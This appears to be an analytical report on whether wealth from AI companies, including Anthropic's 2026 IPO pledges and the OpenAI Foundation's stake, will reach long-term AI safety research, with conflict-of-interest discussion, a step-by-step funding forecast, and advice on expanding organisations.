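Coefficient sometimes invests in private companies that work on AI safety. If it kept the shares, it could profit from policies that it also paid people to promote. In October 2026 it announced that by default it would give its shares in private AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation as soon as it received them, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would have a stake in the companies. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

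The policy removes the most direct conflict, but Coefficient has supported the charity for 15 years and could still benefit indirectly. Suppose Coefficient plans to give the charity $100 million, and the donated shares turn out to be worth $60 million. If Coefficient then reduces its own grant to $40 million, the charity is no better off and Coefficient has saved $60 million. There is no sign that Coefficient intends to do this, and the charity says it could use $4–5 billion of new money over six years. Coefficient could rule this out by promising to ignore the value of the shares when deciding future grants. The policy also doesn't cover the personal investments of Coefficient's donors.

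Rules for individual staff are useful for simpler cases. Coefficient Giving tells employees to refuse gifts from grantees where they politely can, disclose any worth more than $50, and get approval before accepting outside pay. But friendships, relationships and future jobs can affect judgement more than small gifts. Transformer notes that METR began at an organisation whose founder is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient, and that METR has hired former staff from Coefficient and from frontier AI companies. In a field this small, banning such ties would exclude many of the people best able to judge the work. It is more practical to require people with close ties to stay out of a decision, and to publish the fact that they did.

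Outside advisers can have conflicts of interest too. The panel that comments on disputed Survival and Flourishing Fund grants includes FAR.AI, which receives money from the fund and may compete with other applicants. The panel can't veto grants, which limits the harm. If funders published their reasons for each large grant, people outside these networks could check the decisions, but Coefficient stopped writing public summaries of most grants in 2025, before it made its largest ones.

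## Will the wealth of AI companies reach long-term safety research?

Some of it probably will, but much less than the headline figures. Together, the amount Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to charity and the amount the OpenAI Foundation already holds for charitable purposes come to about $280 billion. Nearly all of this wealth is still in company shares, the Anthropic pledges allow long delays, and the donors have named many causes besides AI safety.

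### From shares to grants

Before shares can fund a researcher's salary, their owner needs permission to sell them or give them away, and then someone has to find a project worth funding. If an employee gives $10 million of shares to a donor-advised fund in 2027 and recommends the first grant from it in 2030, no researcher receives any of that money until three years after the donation.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

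| Source | Value | How binding is it? | Stated causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | Apparently a personal promise with no public timetable | No joint list |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | Needed stockholders' approval when announced, and the company will own the fund | The effects of AI on jobs, as one example |
| Anthropic employees | Unknown | A completed gift is final, but a donor-advised fund can wait years to make grants | Each employee chooses |
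| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | The charity already holds the stake | Disease, "AI resilience", civil society |

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good". The founders' pledge covers about 7.5% of the company and the fund another 5%, so the remaining 7.5% presumably comes from employees' gifts and the shares Anthropic adds to match them. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that early hires had a 3:1 match, so $1 million from one of them would have become $4 million for charity.

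Anthropic's public benefit fund will be a limited-liability company, not a charity. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains that such a company can disclose less and is exempt from the rule that private foundations pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. A private foundation with $75 billion would have to pay out about $3.75 billion a year, while Anthropic's fund could legally pay out nothing. One advantage of the structure is that the fund could give money directly to people who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic can't claim a tax deduction until it moves shares to a public charity, so it has some reason to do that eventually.

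Little of the fund is likely to go to outside safety research. Anthropic says its work on safety and interpretability will continue inside the company, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. It has also ruled out lobbying and political donations.

The founders' plans are vaguer. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press that she expected the company's success to bring more money for disease research and for sharing prosperity around the world. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will soon give to a government savings programme for children. Several founders have close ties to effective altruism, which has funded AI safety for years, so some of them will very likely support the field, though none seems to have said how much they will give.

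### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest US charity by assets. It started 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times* on a new tax filing. The stake is probably worth more now but is hard to sell. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027.

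The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. Nearly all of this, $40.5 million, went to 208 community groups in a single set of grants, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The foundation received its stake only that October, so the percentage isn't a fair guide to its plans.

The OpenAI Foundation has since made grants faster. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *New York Times* report. The $1 billion is still only 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule for private foundations would require more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation.

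These are the largest amounts it has announced for 2026.

| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million to start |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million |
| Public health data | More than $125 million |
| Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |

AI resilience makes up about a fifth of this total, and safety research is only part of AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, divides it into defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought the main task was solving alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see it as "only one part of the puzzle". The model safety work would support independent testing, ways of checking that companies use models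 safely, and alignment research. If the four areas shared $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving alone committed to technical safety in 2025.

The foundation also hopes to invest $25 billion over a longer period in both AI resilience and curing diseases, but it hasn't said how it will divide the money between them.

The OpenAI Foundation is much more open about some of its other programmes than about AI resilience. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes individual projects, such as one that will publish data on how drug molecules spread through the body. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists all 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million. By 1 November, Manifund had found neither a list of AI resilience grants nor a way to apply for them. There may be good reasons to keep some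 biosecurity and cybersecurity grants private, but those wouldn't explain the silence about ordinary alignment research. The team is small, so it may simply be slow.

Another concern is that most of the people overseeing the OpenAI Foundation's grants for independent scrutiny of OpenAI also help to run the company. In June, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reported that the foundation had no executive director and that all but one of its directors also had a vote on the company's board. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, is one of them. In September the foundation added Paul Christiano, who knows alignment research well and had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, to its board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

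### A forecast, step by step

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to the amount donors intend to give. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects about $40 billion if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

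Ransohoff's lower figure amounts to 10% a year of about $370 billion in assets, for every cause. To find out how much of that might go to long-term safety research, multiply five numbers:

yearly funding = *A* × *s* × *p* × *c* × *r*

*A* is the value of the assets, *s* the share that owners can sell, *p* the yearly payout, *c* the share of giving that goes to AI safety, and *r* the share of AI safety money that goes to long-term research rather than policy work, training or research on current products. The percentages below are illustrative.

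| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $370 billion | $370 billion | $370 billion |
| Share that owners can sell | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Yearly payout | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| **Giving to all causes** | **$4.6 billion** | **$18.5 billion** | **$29.6 billion** |
| Share for AI safety | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Share of that for long-term research | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Long-term safety research** | **$0.09 billion** | **$1.4 billion** | **$5.3 billion** |

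Every column starts with the same assets, but the results differ by a factor of nearly 60. Even the cautious payout may be too high for the OpenAI Foundation, which has approved spending far less than 5% of its wealth this year.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a model posted on an effective altruism forum in July, gives a more detailed forecast. It starts with $310.7 billion: $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders and $10.9 billion from its employees. After accounting for payout rates, competing causes and limits on selling, it forecasts $6.84 billion a year for AI safety from 2028, up from $0.41 billion in 2027. The founders contribute $3.68 billion of the 2028 figure and the foundation $3.17 billion, with nothing from employees.

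Both contributions look optimistic. If the founders paid out 10% of their $78.3 billion each year, 47% of that payout would have to go to AI safety to reach $3.68 billion. The foundation's $3.17 billion would be about 24 times the $130 million it announced in June for all AI resilience work.

The forecast also depends on its starting values. Since it was made in July, a rise in Anthropic's share price has increased the value of the founders' pledge to $112 billion. If the forecast's $78.3 billion pool represents the shares they have pledged, updating it to $112 billion would raise their contribution to about $5.3 billion and the total to $8.4 billion. A 50% fall in the share price would cut the new contribution to about $2.6 billion. Using a much higher estimate of employees' wealth, $60 billion, raises total assets to $359.8 billion but doesn't change the annual result, which excludes employees'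 giving. That omission probably makes the forecast too low, since employees have a generous donation match and many already give.

The jump in 2028 is also too sudden. PierreChuzeville assumed that both the founders and the foundation could sell many more shares that year. Anthropic listed in 2026, so some of its money could arrive in 2027, while OpenAI's depends on a listing that hasn't happened.

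The model then caps the amount the field could use well in 2028 at $0.92 billion. About $20 billion in unspent money would accumulate between 2028 and 2032, before the field could absorb a full year's funding in 2033. The cap seems too low as an estimate of what funders will commit, because Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than that in 2026, but it may be closer to what organisations can spend well in a year. At $500,000 per person for salary, computing and overheads, $6.84 billion would pay for almost 13,700 people, about 12 times McAleese's count of the whole field.

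On the other hand, the field's capacity in the model grows by almost 50% a year to reach $14.86 billion in 2035. The number of technical safety staff has grown by perhaps 25–35% a year. If capacity grew by 30% a year from the same starting point, the field couldn't absorb $6.84 billion until about 2036.

### Falling share prices and competing causes

The two largest sources of new money depend on the same industry. Pollard cites high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at NVIDIA as reasons for doubt. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to summaries accompanying EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A lower valuation of OpenAI would immediately reduce the value of the foundation's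 assets.

Existing funders may not provide much protection. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. They didn't name the nonprofit, so it is unclear how much of Coefficient's future giving depends on those shares.

Funding safety research from the wealth of AI companies has an advantage, because fast AI progress should bring in more money when the field needs it. If progress stalls, the companies may lose value, but the world may also need less safety research. However, share prices can fall for other reasons. Competition could drive down the price of using AI while models keep getting more capable, leaving safety researchers with less money and more to do.

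Safety research also has to compete with many other causes for donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply more of the mobile phones people need to receive payments. Animal welfare groups are preparing for donations too. Someone who left Anthropic rich might reasonably decide that AI companies can pay for their own safety research and that the money would be better spent on fighting malaria.

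### Depending on the companies

Researchers who accept this money may end up investigating the companies that created it. A donor with Anthropic shares can want Anthropic to be safe and still be reluctant to fund a campaign for a long pause in AI development, because a pause could destroy much of the donor's wealth. Technical research is less of a threat to that wealth. So even if no donor interferes with a study, the field could shift towards work that AI companies find acceptable.

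Safety researchers may depend on AI companies for models and computing power as well as money. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises a job managing arrangements for model access and computing with OpenAI and other suppliers. A safety group could therefore rely on OpenAI shares to fund its salaries and on OpenAI itself to run its experiments.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which the company has invited Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models and safeguards on site. The rules cover publication, cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Altman had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Such access is valuable,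 but OpenAI can still decide what the assessors see, even if someone else pays them.

Donors could reduce the financial side of this dependence by selling their shares early and giving the cash to a fund whose managers they can't replace. Some organisations may prefer to avoid the money, as the Astralis Foundation does. That protects their independence, but they will have fewer donors to choose from as AI wealth grows.

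### Should organisations expand now?

The best reason to expand before the money arrives is that training supervisors and grantmakers takes years. If organisations wait until 2028 to start, donors may leave their money in donor-advised funds or choose causes that are ready for it. An organisation with good managers and a plan for its next 20 hires will also persuade new donors more easily.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund shows the risk of relying on expected donations. People had left jobs and started projects because they expected its money, and then had to compete for the funding that remained. Anthropic is a real business with large revenues, so its shares are unlikely to lose their value as suddenly as FTX's money disappeared. But donors can still change their minds, and employees who have waited years to sell their shares may want to spend money on themselves first, such as by buying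 a house.

A research group that spends $10 million a year and has $30 million in firm commitments would run out of money in 18 months if it doubled its spending. If it grew to $15 million a year instead, the money would last two years, giving it longer to see what new donors do after the first selling restrictions end. The slower plan would forgo some research if the new donations arrived on time, but it would avoid many layoffs if they didn't.

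Expansion is easiest to defend when an existing funder has already promised the money. Without such a promise, it makes sense to hire grantmakers and research managers first, because they are already scarce. Hiring large teams of new researchers or signing long leases on computing is much riskier when the money depends on shares that nobody has sold yet.
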